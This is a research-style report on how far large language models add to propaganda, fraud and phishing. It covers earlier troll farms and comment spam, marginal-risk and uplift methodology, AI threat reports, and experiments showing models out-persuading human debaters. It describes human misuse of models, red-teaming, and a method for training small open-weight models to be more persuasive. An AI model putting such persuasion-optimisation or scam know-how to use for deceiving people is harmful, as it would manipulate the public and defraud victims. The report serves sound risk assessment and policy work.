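# What Large Language Models Add to Propaganda, Fraud and Other Misuse

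## What could propagandists and fraudsters already do without language models?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It can then draft an essay, translate a letter or chat for weeks in the voice of an invented person. If developers connect it to other software so that it can search the web, send messages or run programs with little supervision, the field calls it an agent. In February 2019, the company OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. People have argued since then about whether such programs give propagandists, fraudsters and other malicious actors much that they lacked before.

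How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how people access it. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users send it requests through a website or an API, an interface for other software. The developer can monitor these requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model without the developer seeing.

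Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests: training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account. Someone running an open-weight model can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. Even on hosted models, safeguards have trouble with requests that look innocent. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* that safeguards mostly target explicit harms such as hate speech or illegal acts. A friendly chat that will end in fraud may contain nothing explicitly harmful for weeks.

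Any claim about what these models add has to start from what people could do without them, which was a good deal.

### Paid posters

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, is among the best-documented examples from before language models. Its staff posed online as ordinary citizens, at first mostly Russians and later Americans too. A US grand jury indicted the company in February 2018 for interfering in the 2016 presidential election. The indictment, which BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* prints in full, describes a firm with hundreds of employees and separate departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. More than eighty people worked on the American project by July 2016.

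By that September the monthly budget had passed 73 million rubles, or $1.25 million. A later criminal complaint put the proposed budget for January 2016 to June 2018 at more than $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged with Interfering in U.S. Political System*. Both sums cover all of Project Lakhta, which targeted audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union as well as the United States. These are prosecutors' allegations, though former staff and Russian reporters describe much the same operation.

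The work paid well by local standards. In RFE/RL's *The Trolls Who Came In From The Cold*, from 2015, a former employee put her pay at 40,000 rubles a month, when most journalists earned 25,000 to 30,000. Another ex-employee, in Business Insider's *Russian internet trolls are trained to spread propaganda in three-person teams*, described a daily quota, apparently shared by the team, of 135 comments of at least 200 characters each. If each person wrote a third of them over twenty working days a month, wages alone would come to about 44 rubles a comment, or 75 US cents at the indictment's exchange rate. Though low for human work, that is far more than it would cost to have a program write the comment.

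The agency's managers had considered using programs instead of people. In 2013 a reporter applied for a job there, and her interviewer told her the firm had settled on people because robots work mechanically and search engines such as Yandex sometimes ban them. Ben Nimmo and Aric Toler recount the exchange in GIJN's *How They Did It*, a history of the Russian reporting on the agency.

In the three-person teams, one employee played a critic of the government and the other two answered with a picture and a link, so that readers saw the critic lose the argument. On the American project, supervisors circulated lists of US holidays, ran day and night shifts to fit US time zones and reviewed posts to see whether they passed as American. Staff also got advice and help from real Americans by writing to them privately, which they could not have done with a template. Someone at a Texas grassroots group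 advised them to concentrate on "purple states", the ones either party might win. A Trump campaign volunteer agreed to supply signs for a rally, and another American took money to build a cage on a flatbed truck.

The agency's employees also got bored and talked to outsiders. One recruit in 2013 admitted to copying texts from Wikipedia because no managers read the posts. Journalists exposed the agency within weeks of its registration, two of them by applying for jobs there. Lyudmila Savchuk worked there for two months in late 2014, told the press what she had seen and then sued. The Moscow Times' *Ex-Kremlin Internet Troll Wins Suit Against Ex-Employer* reports that a court awarded her one ruble. Estimates of the agency's headcount range from about 400 to 900 people, any of whom could have leaked information.

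Savchuk also described the agency's version of a content farm, a website that publishes cheap articles in bulk. A group of employees posed as journalists and ran fake Ukrainian news sites under names such as Kharkiv News. Such a site makes a false story look respectable and gives commenters something to link to, but it still needs people to write the articles, or at least copy them.

China's government worked on a far larger scale. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, estimated that it fabricated about 448 million social media posts in 2013. They started with 43,757 such posts found in leaked emails from the propaganda office of one district, Zhanggong. They estimated that the district produced about 154,000 posts in one year, including posts from accounts missing from the leak. They then scaled this figure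 up by the number of internet users, to 10.65 million for the province and 448 million for the country. This method assumes that other places behave like Zhanggong, and the estimate has no formal margin of error, so the total is better read as an order of magnitude.

The article's claim that the government fabricated one in every 178 posts on commercial sites looks wrong. By its own count, only 212 million of the fabricated posts went to commercial sites, out of some 80 billion posts in all, or about one in 380.

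King and colleagues found that government offices had produced 99.3% of the leaked posts. They found no evidence that the writers received extra pay, despite rumours that each post earned them fifty Chinese cents, about eight US cents. They also searched for signs of bots and concluded that individual people had written the posts. The writing was undemanding. About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading for China and its revolutionary history, and almost none argued with anybody. A state that already employs the writers can evidently flood a conversation by hand at little extra expense, and better arguments might not have made that kind of distraction any more effective.

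### Templates, synonyms and machine translation

Software could produce this sort of volume for almost nothing, as long as nobody read the messages closely. The clearest case is from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, invited public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules against internet providers favouring some traffic over the rest. Pew Research Center analysed the 21.7 million comments and found that only 6% were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. Messages on both sides arrived in these bursts, often with identical or nearly identical wording, as posts from bots (programs that post automatically) would.

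Text-spinning software disguises repeated text by swapping in synonyms. In HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017), Jeff Kao traced 1.3 million comments to one synonym-swapping template with around twenty slots. According to Quartz's *A spambot made over a million anti-net neutrality comments to the FCC*, three interchangeable phrases for each slot would yield 3 to the power of 20, or about 3.5 billion, different comments. Kao thought he could write the program "in an hour or so".

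A simple search for duplicates misses spun text. Kao caught it by converting each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouping the comments whose numbers were close together. The comments in one enormous group all made the same slightly stilted argument in different words. Such repetition exposes a campaign only if somebody checks for it, and Kao did not publish until November, after the official comment period had ended on August 30.

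Text was not the expensive part, either. The New York Attorney General found that an industry coalition, Broadband for America, had paid $4.2 million to generate and submit 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The money was meant to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but the coalition's contractors made up the responses and signed them with real consumers' names. A 19-year-old college student on the other side of the dispute submitted nearly as many comments, 7.7 million, under fake names.

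Machine translation had also been free on the web for years. It could convey the meaning of a message in another language, which is enough for a slogan, but passing for a native speaker over a long exchange is harder. When Gressel and colleagues interviewed people from scam operations in 2024 and 2025, they learned that workers routinely pasted translated text into OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to polish it, apparently because the raw translation was not good enough.

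### Fraud in bulk and by hand

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to get people to click a link or give up information such as a password. In bulk phishing, the attacker sends everybody the same template. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* calls attacks like this scalable, because their cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, and contrasts them with targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so she needs victims who are worth much more than average and a way to identify them.

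*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) explains that bulk lures, such as a lottery win or an unpaid parcel fee, need little individual labour before the money comes in. Tech-support scams also start with automated lures, but a scammer on call then takes over with anyone who responds, and has to keep the conversation going long enough to get a payment or access to a computer. Both kinds of scam usually bring in less than $2,000 per victim. Blacklists and content filters have also become better at stopping mass lures, which is one reason some scammers moved to slower methods.

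Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. The attacker picks someone worth robbing, studies that person's job and contacts, and writes a message that one of those contacts might send. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a forecast of how AI might change crime and conflict, observed that the most advanced versions take a lot of skilled labour. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) still described the traditional method as slow and labour-intensive. Researching a target can easily cost more than the attack brings in. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get a thief into a bank account, but that finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would bankrupt the thief.

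Writing may be the smaller part of that labour. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) used the security firm Mandiant's records of real attacks to make an initial list of three bottlenecks in phishing: gathering information about the target, building the malicious link or attachment, and delivering it. Writing the email is not on the list, although the paper predicts that AI will make phishing emails more convincing.

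Software could already tailor some messages automatically. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) cites a 2016 experiment, three years before GPT-2, in which AI-driven spear phishing on Twitter got a response rate of 34%, almost as high as a human attacker's. But tweets were limited to 140 characters at the time, and a message that short only has to get the target to click, not sustain a conversation.

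Romance-baiting relies on weeks of conversation, in which the scammer builds a relationship with the victim before steering them into a fake investment. It is commonly called pig butchering, a name some researchers avoid as dehumanising. Spokoyny and colleagues cite an estimate that victims lost $75 billion between 2020 and 2024. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, and Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Their account is based on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, including 115 low-level scammers, most of whom were survivors of trafficking.

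The compounds had made building intimacy with targets routine work. Workers handled dozens of conversations at once, largely by copying from scripts, after training in skills such as giving a target "emotional value". A playbook let newcomers with no experience start quickly. A replica of an investment website cost a little over $200, and a profile set up with someone's identity papers cost $70 to $100. But a syndicate also had to recruit or traffic its workers, house them, enforce quotas with threats and keep the police away from a very visible building.

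Even so, this forced labour was cheap. Insiders told the researchers that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers still cost less than using a model through an API.

Before language models, propagandists and fraudsters needed people to hold their conversations. Spokoyny and colleagues, who built a system that plays the victim in order to study scammers, write that software could not feasibly sustain open-ended conversation over long periods until recently. An hour of programming was enough to send a templated message to a million people, but they all received nearly the same text, and the software couldn't answer anyone who wrote back. People could answer, but only in the languages they knew, and someone had to train them and pay or threaten them to do the work. Can a language model write and converse as well as a person for about the price of a template?

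## How can anyone tell what a language model adds?

Even if a language model can write convincing fake news and scam emails, propaganda and fraud may not get much worse. A fake news article still needs readers, and a scam email still has to get past the spam filter. The important measure is the difference between the harm people do with a model and the harm they would have done without it.

That difference is usually called marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) worked out a way to assess it for open-weight models. They define it as the extra risk to society from deliberate misuse of these models, beyond what hosted models or older technology such as web search already allow. They had to explain that "marginal" here means additional, because some readers thought they were calling the risk low.

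### Six steps

The method adapts threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Spear phishing is a convenient example.

An analyst starts by identifying who the attackers are, what resources they have and what exactly they would do with the model. A criminal with few skills who has a model write personalised emails to a company's staff is a specific enough threat to assess, while "AI-enabled fraud" is too vague. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

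The analyst next assesses the existing risk, meaning how much spear phishing already occurs and how much damage it does. The analyst then lists the existing defences, such as spam filters, warnings built into operating systems and laws against fraud.

The analyst looks for evidence of added risk only at the fourth step. A model that repeats Wikipedia's information about a virus duplicates an existing risk. A machine-written phishing email adds little risk if the filters that stop human-written ones also stop it. The analyst applies the same scrutiny to hosted models because their safeguards can fail, and should not assume that keeping a model's weights private prevents the misuse.

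Defenders will also react, so the fifth step is to judge how easily they could deal with whatever is new, perhaps using the same models. A risk that a modest change to email filters would remove matters less than one that nobody knows how to stop. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or get cheaper, so that critics can see where they disagree.

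Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against these steps, one each on spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of people who had not consented, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven were incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections in email services. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation showed that models make text cheaper, but not whether propagandists need more text or whether the text works on anyone. It also left out the cost of running accounts and dodging moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think probably exceeds the cost of writing.

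The exception was Thiel and others' 2023 study of child sexual abuse material. It found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums it examined, and it traced most of the computer-generated images to one family of openly available models. It also described possible defences and their weaknesses.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that gaps of this kind do not make a study wrong. But a study with these gaps does not, on its own, demonstrate either that there is added risk or that there is none. People on each side of the argument tend to forget one of these two limits.

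Kapoor and colleagues used this method and reached different conclusions for different misuses. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software. Attackers had long had automated tools for that, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and defenders use the same tools. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images. People could already make these in Photoshop, but a suitably altered open-weight model lets someone with no skill make them of a particular person, on a phone, and nobody can withdraw the model.

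The finding of low marginal risk for software rested partly on the lack of known cases in early 2024, and it has since become less reliable. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes individuals who used the company's hosted models to break into many organisations at once. Any finding of low marginal risk should therefore include the date it was made.

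The six steps also offer no way to weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits, and they do not help with threats that nobody has thought of.

### Uplift and harm

Anthropic prefers the word "uplift", which it defines as the boost in capability that AI gives, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". It looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth, meaning roughly how fast an operation runs, how many targets it takes on and how far it gets with each.

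This definition combines the actor's gain and the resulting harm, which often differ in size. One advertising agency in Anthropic's report used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages on some seventy fake news sites. The gain in scale was large, but most of the articles attracted little visible attention from real readers. It is clearer to use "uplift" for what the actor gains and "marginal risk" for the harm that follows once defenders have responded. Anthropic similarly distinguishes how autonomously a model acts from how serious an attack is. In several of the most serious break-ins it reports, a human directed every step.

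*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts methods for studying malicious use by what they can establish. Plausibility means that a system can do the harmful task at all, even once. Performance is how well, reliably and cheaply it does the task compared with the alternatives. Observed use is whether anyone actually uses it that way. In 2023, for example, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers and the press took notice, but the exercise showed only plausibility, because nobody had checked whether the students could have found the same information with Google. Later studies that made a comparison had less clear results.

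Even observed use stops short of harm, of course. A fraudster can use a model every day and catch nobody.

### Compared with what?

How much a language model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a novice with a new model can write 40 convincing, personalised scam emails in a day.

| Baseline (invented numbers) | Emails a day | What the novice with the new model manages |
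|---|---|---|
| The same novice with web search and templates | 5 | 35 more, or eight times as many |
| An expert working without a model | 50 | 10 fewer |
| The same novice with an older model that anyone can download | 36 | 4 more, or 11% |

The top row alone suggests that the model turns incompetent amateurs into a threat. But a novice using the model appears to be no improvement on the expert. A gang that already employs the expert would gain nothing by replacing her with the novice and the model, unless they cost much less, which they may well do. The table also doesn't show what the expert could do with the model, which would need a separate test.

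The bottom row matters most to a developer deciding whether to release the new model. Withholding it would reduce the novice's output by only four emails a day, because the novice could still use the older model, which no one controls anymore. But language models as a whole have added 35 emails a day. None of these figures measures how many people would fall for the emails.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline "pre-AI" if it excludes modern AI systems and "post-AI" if it includes the riskiest models already available. A pre-AI baseline might be the technology of 2023. The paper finds that developers do not consistently specify in their safety policies which baseline they mean. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted at least six companies whose policies, as of October 2025, explicitly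 or implicitly took competitors' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company with such a policy might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

The argument for this is that a criminal turned away by one company would go to the other. That is true only if criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three. They also point out that a company rarely knows enough about a rival's safeguards to be sure they are weaker. They add that a regulator would be unlikely to relax safety rules for an airline because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

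Some analysts compare the risk with AI to the risk without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks an attack such as phishing into separate risk factors and estimates each twice, first assuming that AI has no significant effect and then assuming that every attacker uses it fully. It counts the difference as marginal risk. The baseline is also an estimate, but critics can dispute particular numbers in it.

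### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather comes from testing a model on its own. Developers recruit red-teamers, people who try to get the model to do something harmful, and run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They can do this before release, without putting the public at risk. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is inconclusive, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training might bring the ability out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They add that a company under pressure to release a product may not look very hard for such abilities.

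A model's abilities are also a poor guide to what criminals will do. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) give the example of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool image-recognition software. One 2013 paper on the subject has been cited more than 7,700 times, yet they know of no documented case in which attackers used the sophisticated version to do harm in a working system, and people who want to fool a camera wear a mask instead.

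A test can also measure the wrong ability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately make their emails obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a benchmark that rewards fluent, believable emails is a poor measure of how useful a model is for this sort of fraud.

Head-to-head experiments come closer because they include a baseline. Researchers randomly assign people to receive either a model's output or a human's, then compare the effects. In one study that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. This is good evidence that a model can pass for a constituent, but we can't infer from it what legislators would do once thousands of such letters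 arrived and their staff grew suspicious.

In a related design, often called an uplift study, researchers give one group a model and let the other use only the web. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, lists problems with these studies. Samples are often small. Search engines now include AI, so the group without the model may still get AI help, and some participants may consult a chatbot after hours. These problems tend to hide a real difference between the groups. Performance also depends on how well the researchers motivate participants, who, unlike criminals, have little at stake.

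Studies that compare a model with people need to measure human performance as carefully as the model's. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for more rigour and transparency here. This matters because outperforming hurried volunteers does not show that a model can outperform a professional fraudster. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do, instead of testing statistically whether uplift occurred. Such a description would help in designing safeguards, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release a model, which requires at least a rough idea of the size of the effect.

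Some experiments nobody should run. Researchers cannot hand a new model to the Internet Research Agency to see what it does with it.

The best evidence of how propagandists and criminals actually use models is usually a threat report, in which an AI company publishes what it found about misuse of its own service. Real use often surprises people. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide.

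An AI company can observe misuse only on its own service. It cannot see what a customer does with a rival's model or with an open-weight model on a private computer. Its monitoring also misses some misuse, and the people who escape detection may well be more skilful than those who are caught. Collecting more public cases does not solve this problem, and can make the evidence more misleading if the hidden cases are of a different kind.

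The company then chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they cannot show how common misuse is. Once an influence operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it itself, so it relies on public reporting, outside research and data from other companies.

Anthropic also bans the accounts it catches. Most of the propaganda it found drew little or no genuine engagement, but in several cases it had shut the operation down before an audience could form. This benefits the public, but it means nobody learns how far those operations would have spread. The cases lack a proper baseline too. Anthropic writes that campaigns run by individuals would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is its investigators' informed judgement, not a comparison with similar people who lacked the model.

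AI companies also have an interest in how the public sees the threat. A dramatic case makes a company's model look powerful and the company look vigilant, while evidence of heavy damage would embarrass it, so its reports could be biased toward overstating or understating the threat. Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models and points to their safeguards. That may be true, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether there was no misuse or the company failed to notice it.

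Aggregate statistics, such as police figures on fraud, cover everyone, whichever model they used, and count what happens after defenders have responded. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a jump in phishing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks phishing, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back.

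This is reasonable, though weaker than it looks. A count of attacks does not show whether each one became more convincing. The loss of Freenom could have hidden a rise that models caused, and criminals may have been slow to adopt them, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. The figures also stop in 2024, before the agents in Anthropic's report. More fundamentally, a national total cannot show what would have happened without language models.

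### Waiting for proof

When evidence is this patchy, demanding proof of marginal risk can become a reason to do nothing until people get hurt. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare such demands to those made about tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for better evidence helped to delay regulation and protect industry. They still want governments to heed evidence, but think the first aim of regulation should be to find it. That aim seems especially apt for misuse, because AI companies hold the records that outsiders would need to prove anything.

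Small additions can also accumulate. If each new model adds 10% to what a fraudster can do with the last one, every release looks modest, but after eight of them the fraudster can do more than twice as much. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes the same complaint about many developers acting at once, since ten companies that each add 1% in a month raise the total by about 10%. A developer can also make any increase look acceptable by splitting it into smaller, more frequent releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release only against earlier ones a "slippery slope", because nobody can take the weights back later.

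These are good objections to a baseline that moves with every release, but not to measuring a difference. A fixed baseline shows the accumulated increase, as when the invented novice went from 5 emails a day to 36 and then to 40. A developer can report both the fixed comparison, which shows how much the danger has grown, and the moving one, which shows what holding back this particular model would achieve. Williams and colleagues criticise competitor baselines but still think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate. The six steps also don't require waiting until people have been harmed, since two of them deal with future defences and uncertain assumptions.

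How much proof to require should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds robust evidence for some harms, including those from AI-generated media, while the evidence for others still comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Scams and fake posts are numerous, and most do limited damage individually, so investigators can learn from early cases and the developer of a hosted model can tighten access in response. An engineered pandemic would not give them that chance to learn. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer tighten access, even in response to ordinary fraud, which is a reason to ask for more evidence before an open-weight release than before a hosted one.

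## Do language models persuade better than people?

In text conversations, the strongest models now change people's minds more than skilled human persuaders do, at least when researchers pay the listeners to take part. For single written messages, the evidence is older and shows a smaller difference between models and people. Nearly all of this evidence comes from head-to-head experiments, which cannot show whether a propagandist or fraudster would get the same results.

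### Single messages

The experiment closest to real propaganda used GPT-3, a model that is now very old. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues started with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run from Iran or Russia. One claimed that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. The researchers had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic, giving it a sentence or two containing the original's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate. They rejected its output only if the length was wrong.

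In a December 2021 survey of 8,221 US adults, 24.4% of those who had read no article on a topic agreed with the propaganda's main claim. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's version was slightly less persuasive, but it took almost no human work.

A little human work closed the gap between the machine-written articles and the real propaganda. Two of the 18 machine-written articles never made the intended claim, and dropping them brought agreement to 45.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the result for the real propaganda. Rewriting the prompt in fluent English, without dropping any articles, brought agreement to 46.4%. Rewriting the prompt and then keeping only the best article on each topic brought it to 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda.

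That last figure makes the model look more persuasive than it is. The "best" article was the one that scored highest in the survey itself, and a propagandist could not know which one that was without running a survey too. Picking the highest of three noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the winner is, and the human authors got only one try each.

The human articles were not a demanding standard, since only 52.4% of readers thought them well written and 38.7% found them trustworthy. But they are the right comparison for judging what a model adds for the people who produce such material.

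A later study, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested messages from GPT-4 against those from human persuasion experts on 4,955 people. GPT-4 rivalled the experts overall and did better on some issues. Telling it to write as a committed Democrat or Republican did not make it significantly more persuasive. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that machine-written messages shifted views even on polarised issues such as an assault weapons ban.

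Larger models seemed unlikely to persuade much better. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports a test of 24 models and a set of human-written messages on 25,982 US adults, in which each increase in model size added less persuasiveness than the last. Perhaps any writer would struggle to be unusually persuasive in 200 words on a familiar policy.

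Older research also suggested that AI and people are about equally persuasive. In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments comparing AI and human communicators. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they found no difference in effects on attitudes or behaviour, but that AI was slightly worse at changing what people intended to do. Most of those experiments predate models that can hold a long conversation.

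### Conversations

Early results for live conversation were mixed. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people without these details, but when it had them, it was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed. The same information did not make human debaters more persuasive.

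This result encouraged the fear that models would persuade by tailoring arguments to each target. A much larger study suggests that tailoring matters little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models and then rated it again. On average, their ratings moved 9.4 points further than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This figure is the average shift on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

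Personal information added 0.43 points. The researchers tried putting a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it into the prompt, and training models on that information along with nine demographic and political details. Every method added less than one point.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its points well. A persuader who can make twenty points will probably hit on one that suits the listener even without personal details. Their sample was also fairly small, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details only just reached statistical significance.

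The study by Hackenburg and colleagues shows what makes one model more persuasive than another, but not whether models beat people, because it had no human persuaders for comparison. GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message. In Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), however, neither interaction nor tailoring clearly beat a generic message, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the model or the kind of exchange. Larger models were modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

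Training specifically for persuasion also made models more persuasive, at least open-weight ones. The researchers built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, had the first model draft at least a dozen replies each time, and sent the one predicted to change it most. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method had much less effect on the leading hosted models.

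A propagandist could in principle copy this method without a developer monitoring them. The difficult part would be getting the data, since the predictor was trained on 56,283 conversations in which people had reported their opinions before and after. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind much of this research, withholds most transcripts from its later experiments, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

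Instructions mattered too. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

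### Against experts

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared language models with professional campaign advertisements. A chat with one of four models from 2025 raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. But the models had far more of the participants' time, since the advertisement lasted a minute at most and the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, with an older Claude model, found no significant difference between the chatbot and the advertisement.

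In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders the same format but a much better chance of success. Their four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments covered ten British policy proposals. Half of the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes.

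The AI's weakest opponents were 132 ordinary online workers. To find stronger ones, the researchers ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, then invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had at least reached the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of study. The debaters also earned about £8.50 per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to the AI, and the top prize was £1,000.

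Forty-three debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. The last group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and now earned £140 an hour.

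| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control (points out of 100) | How much further the AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

After coaching, the debaters improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates of an individual's effect exceeded the AI's. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

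Most influence operations do not employ world champions, and the Internet Research Agency's bored recruits probably had more in common with the people in the top row of the table, where the AI's lead is largest. But the experiment also slowed its human persuaders down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out machine-written text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Workers in scam compounds paste from scripts, and a troll with good prepared arguments to paste might have done better than the same person did in the experiment.

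### More claims, faster

The researchers then also slowed the AI down. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI had to keep to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI normally wins because it can fit so many factual claims into a conversation. Slowing the AI down cut its average from about 37 checkable claims to 12. People then rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their ratings of its warmth and understanding fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories,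 shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

The larger 2025 study found a similar pattern. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between all the conditions tested.

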